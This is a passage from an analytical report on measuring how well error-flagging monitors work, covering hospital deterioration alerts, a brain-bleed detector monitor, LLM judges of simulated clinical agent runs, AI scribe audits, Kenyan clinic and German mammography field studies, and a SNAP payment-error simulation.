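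*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied patients whose scores reached the alert level. Those in the monitoring programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital alert system identifies at-risk patients, lowers mortality, study finds*, the comparison covered 21 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019 and used patients at similar risk whom the system did not monitor.

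This result is better than those of the randomised trials of kidney alerts, but the evidence is weaker in one respect because patients weren't assigned to the programme at random. Even after adjustment, the groups could have differed in ways that affected survival. The programme also changed several things at once, and Kaiser Permanente credits new working methods and closer collaboration among staff as well as the software. The study therefore supports the programme as a whole, but it can't show how many lives the nurses' screening saved or what would have happened if every alert had gone straight to the ward.

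Hospitals can get stronger evidence without randomising patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated another Epic warning score using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert's cut-off with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the alert. A review team could compare outputs on either side of its own cut-off in the same way. This would show what a flag achieves at the current cut-off, but not how reviewers would cope with twice as many flags.

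Screening could also help an error-review team. Suppose the monitor in the running example raises 200 flags, 40 of which point to real errors. A first reader spends three minutes on each flag and passes on 60, including 36 of the real errors. An expert then spends ten minutes on each of the 60. The two stages take 20 hours, compared with 33 hours and 20 minutes if the expert reviewed all 200. The share of the expert's flags that point to real errors rises from 20% to 60%, but the first reader misses four errors.

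Four out of five flags in the first reader's queue are still false. Kaiser Permanente's nurses could concentrate on such a queue because they were not also caring for patients at the bedside. If the first reader begins to dismiss real errors, the expert will never see them, so the team would need to recheck a sample of the dismissed flags.

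## Tests on stored cases: how well AI error monitors find errors

Hospital logs record how clinicians respond to alerts, but seldom how many problems the software missed. Researchers can measure this by running a monitor on stored cases, which are previously collected outputs for which the correct answers are known. Such a test measures the monitor's catch rate and yield, but not the correction rate, because nobody acts on the flags.

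### Five models that check a brain-scan detector

Fang and colleagues built their monitor for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain. The maker does not disclose the product's design or training data, and hospitals that buy it see only its answers, so the monitor can use only the scan and the answer.

The researchers trained the monitor's five models, which are neural networks with different designs, on 18,370 head scans from a public competition. When all five agree with the detector, radiologists can have more confidence in its answer than usual. When too few agree, the monitor flags the scan. The researchers set the cut-offs with advice from radiologists, after seeing how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. They appear to have tested the cut-offs on the same scans they used to choose them, so the monitor could do somewhat worse on new scans.

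The test used 2,919 scans from the researchers' own institution, 45% of which showed a bleed. The table sorts the scans by whether any of the five models disagreed with the detector.

| | At least one model disagreed | All five agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 454 | 138 | 592 |
| Detector right | 848 | 1,479 | 2,327 |
| Total | 1,302 | 1,617 | 2,919 |

These counts come from the May 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October, according to Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

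If a hospital flagged every scan on which at least one model disagreed, it would raise 1,302 flags (a flag rate of 45%) and catch 454 of the 592 errors (77%), for a yield of 35%. Among the unflagged scans, 8.5% of the detector's answers would still be wrong, compared with 20% of all its answers.

On the 138 missed errors, all five models made the same mistake as the detector. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. The detector and all five models found no bleed in 964 scans, but 117 of these (12%) had one. In a clinic where 5% of scans show a bleed, that figure would be about 1% if the error rates stayed the same.

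A detector and a monitor trained on the same data could be more likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers don't know whether the commercial detector was trained on the same public scans as their five models. They also monitored a second, open-source detector, with the public scans split so that the detector and the monitor were trained on different halves. The results were similar.

Adding models improved the monitor up to about four models, and adding training scans improved it up to about 10,000. The researchers also compared four combinations of network size and training data. For a clinic where few scans show a bleed, the best combination was five small networks trained on only 918 scans. The researchers suggest that large networks trained on all the scans had adapted too closely to the 41% bleed rate in that data.

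### Why the accuracy gain and the false-alarm rate can't be compared

Bleeds are much less common in practice than in the test set. At the researchers' institution, 16.7% of recent scans showed one. They therefore resampled their data to represent settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed, and judged the radiologists' cut-offs by comparing two percentages. One was the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected every flagged error. The other was the false-alarm rate, which measures needless reviews. These are the results for a setting where 5% of scans show a bleed:

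| | When the detector reported a bleed | When it reported no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in accuracy | 38% | 0.41% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.14% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues concluded that flagging reports of a bleed was worthwhile in all three settings. For reports of no bleed, they found a favourable balance only where 30% of scans showed a bleed.

The two percentages have different denominators. In the 5% setting, the detector is right about 94% of the time, so correcting every error could raise its overall accuracy by only about 6%. The 38% gain is possible because it covers only reported bleeds, fewer than half of which are correct. The false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans.

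Converting both percentages to counts makes them comparable. The table gives approximate figures per 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It includes net benefit (caught errors minus weighted false flags) at a threshold probability of 10%.

| Per 1,000 scans | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 65 | 935 |
| Correct reports | 30 | 914 |
| Errors flagged | 11.3 | 3.7 |
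| False flags | 1.4 | 14 |
| Yield | 89% | 21% |
| Net benefit | 11 | 2 |

The flags in the last column fail the researchers' comparison because 1.4% is more than 0.41%. But they find almost four missed bleeds for every 14 needless reviews. A hospital willing to recheck five scans to find one missed bleed should want these flags, because their net benefit at that rate is positive.

The mismatch also makes correcting a false report of a bleed count for far more than finding a missed bleed. There are only 30 correct reports of a bleed, so correcting one false report raises the accuracy of bleed reports by about 3.4%, while one false flag adds 0.1% to the false-alarm rate. One correction therefore outweighs more than 30 false flags. There are 914 correct reports of no bleed, so finding one missed bleed raises the accuracy of no-bleed reports by only 0.11%, which outweighs just one false flag.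 Most doctors would probably want the opposite weighting, since a missed bleed can kill, while a false report usually means someone rechecks a healthy scan.

The counts also show that the best cut-off depends on the share of scans with a bleed. The figures below for the radiologists' cut-offs are estimates calculated from the published percentages.

| Per 1,000 scans | Share with a bleed | Flags | Errors caught | Yield | Net benefit, *p* = 10% |
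|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' cut-offs | 45% | 62 | 41 | 65% | 38 |
| Flag any disagreement | 45% | 446 | 156 | 35% | 123 |
| Radiologists' cut-offs | 5% | 30 | 15 | 49% | 13 |
| Flag any disagreement | 5% | 457 | 39 | 8.5% | −8 |

On the test set, flagging any disagreement is much better. At a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, this rule raises about as many flags as on the test set but finds a quarter as many errors, and the hospital would be better off without the monitor. A hospital that used the test set to choose its cut-off could therefore choose badly.

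All these figures rest on the researchers' assumption that radiologists correct every flagged error. Radiologists also read the scans themselves, so a flag helps only if they would have missed the error without it. The faint bleeds that the detector misses may also be hard for radiologists to see. Flags could then help a lot, though some flagged scans would still be hard to read on a second look. In the Stanford HAI policy brief, five of the researchers who built the monitor ask policymakers to consider requiring healthcare AI vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. The test on stored scans supports trying such monitors, but it didn't measure whether they benefit patients.

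### Two monitors with similar overall scores

A review team that can flag only a few outputs needs to know how many errors are among those the monitor rates most suspicious. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan et al., 2026) tested this on peer reviewers' comments on research papers. Experts had marked 308 of 6,466 comments on language-technology papers (4.8%) as making a factual error about the paper. People wrote 94% of these comments, so the test mainly covers checking human work. The AI-written comments contained only 30 errors, too few to tell whether the monitors do better or worse on them.

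One monitor was the language model GPT-5.5, which read the whole paper and estimated the chance that the comment's main criticism was correct. The other, PremiseCheck, uses two models. GPT-5.5 first rewrites the comment as one to six plain statements, without seeing the paper. For example, if a reviewer asks "Did the authors test other models?", one statement would be that the paper doesn't test other models. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities, because one false statement is enough to make a comment wrong.

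With the same amount of reasoning by GPT-5.5, the two monitors had low AUROCs of 0.630 and 0.632, and PremiseCheck cost about half as much. For the flagging test, Song and colleagues used a version of PremiseCheck that gives the cheaper model each question in 16 wordings. This version had an AUROC of 0.657.

Among the 5% of comments that each monitor rated most suspicious, PremiseCheck found two to three times as many errors as random selection would, while GPT-5.5 did little better than random. Five percent of the comments is 323 flags. Random selection would find about 15 errors in that many comments, so PremiseCheck would find roughly 30 to 45, and 10% to 14% of its flags would be real errors. If flags are worth checking only when at least 10% of them are real errors, PremiseCheck's are just about worth checking and GPT-5.5's are not. PremiseCheck would still miss at least 85% of the 308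 errors, all of which a perfect monitor could catch with 323 flags.

The researchers also simulated an editor who reads the three comments on each paper that the monitor rated most suspicious. In this test, each monitor checked all the comments in a review together, which raised both AUROCs (to 0.69 for PremiseCheck and 0.68 for GPT-5.5). For papers with at least one wrong comment, the editor would find one 40% of the time with PremiseCheck and 29% of the time with GPT-5.5.

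Flagging the longest comments might work as well as using either monitor, because longer comments were wrong more often. Adding PremiseCheck to a ranking by length raised the AUROC by 0.033, to 0.702, so length alone must have an AUROC of about 0.67. That is higher than either monitor's AUROC when it checked comments one at a time. A team would still need to run the same flagging test on the longest 5% of comments before relying on this rule.

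Each PremiseCheck flag also comes with the statement that the paper seems to contradict, so a person can check one claim instead of rereading the paper. This shorter check lowers the threshold probability, an advantage that PremiseCheck's yield doesn't capture. But the statement can mislead. In a sample of 50 false flags, the researchers traced 29 to the rewriting step, where GPT-5.5 had added to the reviewer's point, changed what it referred to or made it vaguer.

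### How much the monitor can see

A monitor also needs the right evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this on runs in which AI agents look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 altered copies, each with one clinical error. In some copies the drug dose was ten times too high, and in others the agent had skipped a blood test that should have come before the order. Six language models judged whether each run was safe.

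| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | 54–56% |
| Also the agent's actions | 39–44% |
| Also the record system's replies | 7% |
| Also the agent's written reasoning | 6–8% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones. Many of the planted errors didn't change the answer, so no judge could have detected them from the answer alone. Seeing the agent's actions helped the judges a lot, and so did seeing the system's replies. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't improve their results overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a test result. An organisation that wants a better monitor may therefore gain more by giving it access to source documents than by buying a larger model.

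Each judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, which determined its flag rate. The table applies the rates that three of the judges had with full information to 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty.

| Judge | Flags | Errors caught | Yield | Net benefit, *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 45 | 36 | 79% | 35 | 34 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 43 | 63% | 42 | 40 | 36 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 181 | 48 | 27% | 45 | 33 | 15 |

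The judge that catches the most errors is best only when a missed error is very costly compared with a check. Gemma is better at 10% and 20%. None of the three comparisons gives the judges an equal flag budget, so they don't show which judge would rank the runs best if each had to flag 50. Ghafouri estimates that the strongest judge's yield would fall from 63% to 25% if only 1% of runs were faulty.

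The judges' mistakes overlapped, so using all six together was only slightly better than using the best one. The judges were good at spotting wrong doses and wrong patients but flagged only about half of the misreported test results. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

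A set of fixed rules complemented the judges. The rules caught every skipped blood test. They always missed wrong drug or test codes, but a majority of the judges caught every run with that error. Together, the rules and the majority caught 97% of the planted errors. However, all the correct runs had passed the same rules before Ghafouri included them in the test, so the rules could not falsely flag any of them. The rules might falsely flag some ordinary runs, which would make the added yield lower than the test suggests.

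### Errors that someone can repair

In all these tests, a caught error counts in full even if nobody could fix it. Park and colleagues instead ranked answers by how much a check was likely to achieve:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{ease of repair} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of a check}}$$

This is close to the reasoning behind the threshold probability, but with ease of repair in place of the correction rate. In their test every check took the same effort, and the researchers set ease and severity by hand for each of five types of error. A wrong number scored 1 for ease, because the source document gives the right figure, and 1 for severity. An answer that stretched a finding beyond its scope scored 0.09 for ease and 2 for severity. An answer with a 90% chance of a scope error therefore has a review value of 0.16, and one with a 50% chance of a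 wrong number has a value of 0.50, so the second is reviewed first even though it is less likely to contain an error.

With only 144 checks available, about 60% of the 360 wrong answers went unreviewed, whether answers were ranked by suspicion alone or by review value. After repairs, 88% of the errors remained under the suspicion ranking and 72% under the review-value ranking.

Part of that gap comes from a weak baseline. Fixed rules classed 160 of the 360 errors as repairable, so 142 errors picked at random would include about 63 repairable ones. The suspicion queue also contained about 142 errors, but only 43 were repairable, because its score happened to favour errors that were hard to repair. With a different suspicion score, ranking by suspicion alone left 77% of the errors in place, and adding ease of repair and severity to the ranking reduced that to 67%.

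The review-value queue also did worse on severe errors. Weighted by severity, 67% of errors were left unreviewed, compared with 55% for the suspicion queue. The review-value queue covered almost every wrong number but none of the scope errors. An organisation whose worst errors are hard to repair might prefer the suspicion queue, especially if a reviewer could withhold a bad answer without correcting it, which Park and colleagues give no credit for.

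When the researchers reduced the share of wrong answers in their invented set from half to 5%, the suspicion queue left 63% of errors unrepaired and the review-value queue left 55%, a gap about half as large as before. The review-value queue's advantage also disappeared when the researchers raised the hand-set scores for ease of repair by 0.2. A team could avoid depending on hand-set scores by recording which types of error its own reviewers manage to fix.

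Some organisations might send a flagged output back to the AI instead of having a person repair it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems respond to this. The systems made decisions about stored patient cases in stages, seeing only what was known at each stage. The researchers took 150 cases in which a system had made an error and continued each one from the first error in several ways. People with clinical backgrounds then rated the results.

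| What the system was told after its error | Error fixed at the next stage | New, potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Its decision was rejected and it should reconsider | 25% | 20% |
| What was wrong, what to do instead and why | 74% | 30% |

A monitor that gives only a score provides little more than the message in the first row, so returning its flags straight to the AI would probably leave most errors uncorrected. The AI corrected many more errors when given a full explanation, but someone who understood the case would have to write it. The corrected decisions also needed another check. Chen and colleagues found that few of the explanations were themselves risky, and they suggest that the AI kept following advice after later test results had made it out of date.

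### What counts as an error

Each of these tests needs a list of the outputs that are actually wrong. In a brain scan, a bleed is either there or not, although a faint one can be hard to confirm. For text, the list depends heavily on who makes it and what instructions they follow.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied errors by AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors and flagged 5,898 as important enough to review. Two other reviewers, also language models, then tried to reject each one, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers accepted 618 findings, in 31% of the notes.

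The researchers then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of deciding which ones were real.

| Who decided | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject any finding it defensibly could | 9% | 28% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10% | 28% |
| More lenient model, with the same instructions | 18% | 55% |
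| Stricter model, told to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79% | 97% |

Every row covers the same scribes and notes. A monitor that flagged notes at random would have a yield of 28% by the first standard and 97% by the last. With a flag budget of 10% of notes, a perfect monitor could catch at most 36% of the faulty notes by the first standard and 10% by the last.

The standard also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict instructions, the share of possible errors accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instructions, it was only 1.2 times as high, and two scribes swapped places in the ranking. The types of error accepted also changed. The panel accepted 4% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 89%.

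Asking clinicians didn't settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 accepted findings to be real errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. Fox and colleagues note that these rejected findings weren't typical, because the panel had rated them as important. Clinicians may apply a standard closer to the lenient one, or they may tend to agree with any error pointed out to them. If reviewers have that tendency, they will also change some correct outputs.

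Clinicians also disagree with each other. In a pilot for their study of AI decisions, Chen and colleagues had ten people with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 decisions, all of which a language model had identified as errors. The raters' agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm had a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Such a narrow selection of cases can make kappa lower than it would be for everyday decisions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical documents were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24 on a similar scale.

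For their main study, Chen and colleagues built a reference standard from three independent ratings of each decision, with senior physicians settling the widest disagreements. A language model's ratings had a kappa with this standard of 0.28 for whether a decision was clinically unacceptable and 0.21 for whether it was potentially unsafe. The model rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the reference standard. If a hospital used the model as a monitor and flagged every decision it rated potentially unsafe, these figures imply that it would catch about 72% of the potentially unsafe decisions and that about 34% of its flags would be correct. If decisions were flagged at random, 23.5% of the flags would be correct.

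A good monitor can have a low yield on this kind of test. Suppose two clinicians each consider 23.5% of decisions unsafe and agree with a kappa of 0.16. A monitor that flagged exactly the decisions the first clinician considered unsafe would have a yield of only about 36% when the second clinician checked its flags. Expert labels can also make a monitor seem to miss more errors than it does. Song and colleagues examined 50 errors that PremiseCheck had missed and found the expert's label questionable in 20.

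## Field studies and simulations: error flags in clinics, cancer screening and benefit offices

Tests on stored cases leave out the person who receives the flag. Two large field studies include that person, but their software flagged human decisions, not AI outputs. One covered clinicians' diagnoses and prescriptions in Kenya, and the other covered radiologists' readings of mammograms in Germany. Their evidence on how often busy professionals act on a flag, and how long it takes them, should apply fairly well to AI error monitors. Their yields may not, because a language model may spot a tired clinician's slips more easily than another model's mistakes. Models can share blind spots, as the brain-scan detector and its five monitoring models did. The people in these studies also received flags on their own work, which they understood better than a reviewer understands an AI's output but had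 more reason to defend.

### Red, yellow and green flags in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, mainly for cases they considered difficult. The researchers warn that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help when they need it.

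In January 2025 Penda made the checks automatic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the record each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can read or ignore. A red flag is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

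Penda tuned the flags by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, stayed red because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised too many red flags about gaps in the patient's history. Many of the gaps were real, but clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote up visits to fill them all, so Penda relaxed that rule. Its engineers also fixed a fault where acknowledging one red flag triggered a check of the next field while it was still half-written, raising another red flag. They added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

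From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed the flags to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could count the flags those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 patient visits to 57 clinicians who saw the flags and 49 who did not. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the software's last response in any category was red. At first this "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. The flags were making little difference, partly because the software was slow and some flags arrived too late to be useful. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who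 saw flags and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

Clinicians who saw flags also learned to avoid them. The share of their visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. By the end of the study, the number of red visits fell by about 40% between the first response and the last in the group with flags, compared with 10% to 20% in the group without. These figures are rough because a visit that starts green can turn red later. The most responsive tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red, but among the least responsive, the share left in red began to rise again towards the end.

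To measure errors, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen flags. The table gives the results from March onwards, after a one-month settling-in period. Its last column shows how often the doctors found an error in visits where the software's final response was red, yellow or green, whether or not the clinician could see that response.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with flags (95% confidence interval) | Visits for each error avoided | Error rate when the final response was red / yellow / green |
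|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 | 33% / 23% / 15% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 | 29% / 33% / 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 | 46% / 35% / 21% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 | 68% / 54% / 34% |

Based on these figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. With errors that common, a red flag on treatment was right about two-thirds of the time, but a third of visits with a green tick contained a treatment error. For the choice of tests, the colours gave no useful information.

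Visits took longer when clinicians had flags, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. At 14 visits for each treatment error avoided, that is roughly 48 minutes of clinician time per error, though the extra time also prevented other kinds of error. The doctors' ratings are a weak point of the study. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). They also judged the care from written notes, and clinicians with flags wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better.

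### A later trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), tested a slightly later version at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and counted treatment failures within 14 days, including cases where the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or came to harm. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians saw flags and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

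After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with flags, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimated that the likely effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so they couldn't tell whether the flags had a smaller benefit.

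In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, and in the second, treatment failed for about one patient in 50. These results are compatible because most of the errors that the doctors marked probably don't cause a failure within two weeks. A fall in errors could therefore leave the failure rate almost unchanged. A hospital that set its threshold probability as if all these errors were dangerous would ask for far too many checks.

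Other differences could also have reduced the effect. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, and some of the control group had probably learned from earlier versions. Even so, experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better in the group with flags.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red flags. They judged the advice definitely or mostly appropriate in 92% of cases and inappropriate or unsafe in 4%. The 92% is probably higher than the yield, because advice can be appropriate even when the clinician hasn't made a mistake. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

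The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 232 outright refusals were among the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice in the other 484. A review team that counted every edit after a flag as a correction could therefore greatly overstate its correction rate.

### Prompts for a second look at mammograms

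In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI software made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

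The software includes what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist first reads the images without a warning. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI rates the images as highly suspicious, a prompt appears and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist can then change the reading or reject the prompt. Vara used older images to set the cut-off so that about 1.5% of examinations would trigger the safety net.

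| Step | Examinations | Share of all examinations read with the software | Number per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score above the cut-off | 3,959 | 1.5% | 19.4 |
| Radiologist saw a prompt | 2,233 | 0.9% | 10.9 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| Cancer found | 204 | 0.08% | 1 |

The prompts yielded at least one cancer for every 11 shown (9.1%). If the software had shown a prompt for every high score, radiologists would have seen 77% more prompts, mostly for images they already considered suspicious. An AI error monitor could similarly reduce interruptions by flagging an output only after a reviewer has approved it, but this works only where someone reads every output anyway.

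The extra reading took little time. Examinations that triggered the safety net took a median of 99 seconds to read, against 30 seconds for those the AI labelled neither normal nor highly suspicious. An extra 69 seconds for each of the 2,233 prompts comes to about 43 hours, or 13 minutes per cancer found. This rough estimate leaves out discussions between radiologists and the recall of 337 women who turned out not to have cancer.

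Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, but the correction rate is unknown because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose prompts they did not accept had cancer. If 2% did, radiologists acted on about 90% of the prompts that pointed to a cancer, and if 10% did, they acted on 64%. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

Counting all 204 cancers may also overstate the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed them, but a second radiologist read every examination and might have caught some. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

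Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women when using it. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for images the AI had already labelled normal. This would have made the software look worse at finding cancer, so the researchers gave more weight to comparable examinations in the two groups. The adjusted increase of one cancer per 1,000 women is close to the 0.8 per 1,000 found through the safety net, which makes both figures more believable. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which AI, used as an additional reader that sent cases to arbitration, also helped find extra cancers.

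The software's "normal" labels were useful too. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images had that label and found cancer in 20 of them, or one in 95, compared with more than one in three women recalled after a safety-net prompt. A programme short of staff might gain as much from fewer needless recalls as from more prompts.

### A simulation of AI flags for food-assistance errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. State offices decide how much each household receives. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Starting in October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible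 errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) warns that automating this work carries risks.

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how well such flags might work if an experienced reviewer checked them before the state paid. The simulation started with errors that auditors had found in real cases from 2024, nearly all of them human mistakes. Instead of running an actual AI system, it assumed that AI could detect only the errors visible in the case file. A mistyped wage would be detectable, for example, but income from a job the applicant never mentioned would not.

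The main assumptions are generous to the AI. It flags 80% of the errors it can detect, 80% of its flags are right, and reviewers fix 80% of the errors it correctly flags. Each flag takes five minutes to check. About 64% of flags therefore lead to a correction, and each correction takes 7.8 minutes of checking. A reviewer's hour costs the state $30 after federal reimbursement, so each correction costs about $3.90.

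Chohlas-Wood compared this with ordinary review, in which a statistical model picks out risky cases and reviewers search them without being told where to look. Checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. In a combined plan, reviewers check all the flags first and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started with an error rate of 6% or more. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, ordinary review brought 25, and the combined plan brought 26. AI flags alone fell short in Massachusetts, for instance, because correcting every error the AI could detect still didn't bring the rate below 6%. Where ordinary review and the combined plan both succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much. The table shows how many jurisdictions got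 below 6% under other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | AI flags alone | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers fix 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers fix 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

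The other tests mostly changed the costs. Ordinary review cost 4.2 times as much as the combined plan when each flag took ten minutes to check, and 8.0 times as much when each took two and a half minutes. The ratio was 3.5 when an ordinary check took five minutes and 14 when it took 20. It fell to 2.8 when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, and to 3.0 when the risk model knew exactly which cases contained errors. Changing the order in which reviewers checked the AI's flags affected the cost in some states but not the number of states that reached the target.

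### Why ordinary review makes the plan less dependent on AI

The combined plan gives reviewers a second chance to find errors that the AI misses. Let *d* be the chance that the AI flags an error, *r* the correction rate and *o* the chance that an ordinary check fixes the error. If the case has no other flags and reviewers have time to search every unflagged case, the chance of fixing the error is

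$$\text{AI flags alone} = d\,r \qquad\qquad \text{combined plan} = d\,r + (1-d)\,o$$

Under the main assumptions, the chance of catching an error is 64% with AI flags alone and 74% with the combined plan. If the AI flags only 60% of errors instead of 80%, the chance falls by 16 percentage points, to 48%, with AI flags alone and by six points, to 68%, with the combined plan. If the AI can't detect an error at all, the chance of catching it is zero with AI flags alone and 50% with the combined plan.

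Ordinary review gives no such protection when reviewers mishandle flags. If they fix 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%, the chance falls by 16 points under both plans, because reviewers never go back to search a flagged case. The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target for the same reason. A different combined plan let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. It brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6% but usually cost more.

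Searching unflagged cases is worthwhile here because the penalties can reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year in some states. In the running example, the search would not be worth the reviewers' time at a threshold probability of 10%, because only 2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong.

Chohlas-Wood never varied the yield separately, although it may be the least certain assumption. If 40% of flags were right instead of 80%, reviewers would have to check twice as many to find the same errors. This would cost about as much as doubling the time per flag, which reduced the combined plan's advantage from 7 times to 4.2 times. At a yield of 10%, each correction would take more than an hour and cost about $31. Reviewers would also miss some errors in wrongly flagged cases, because they don't search flagged cases any further.

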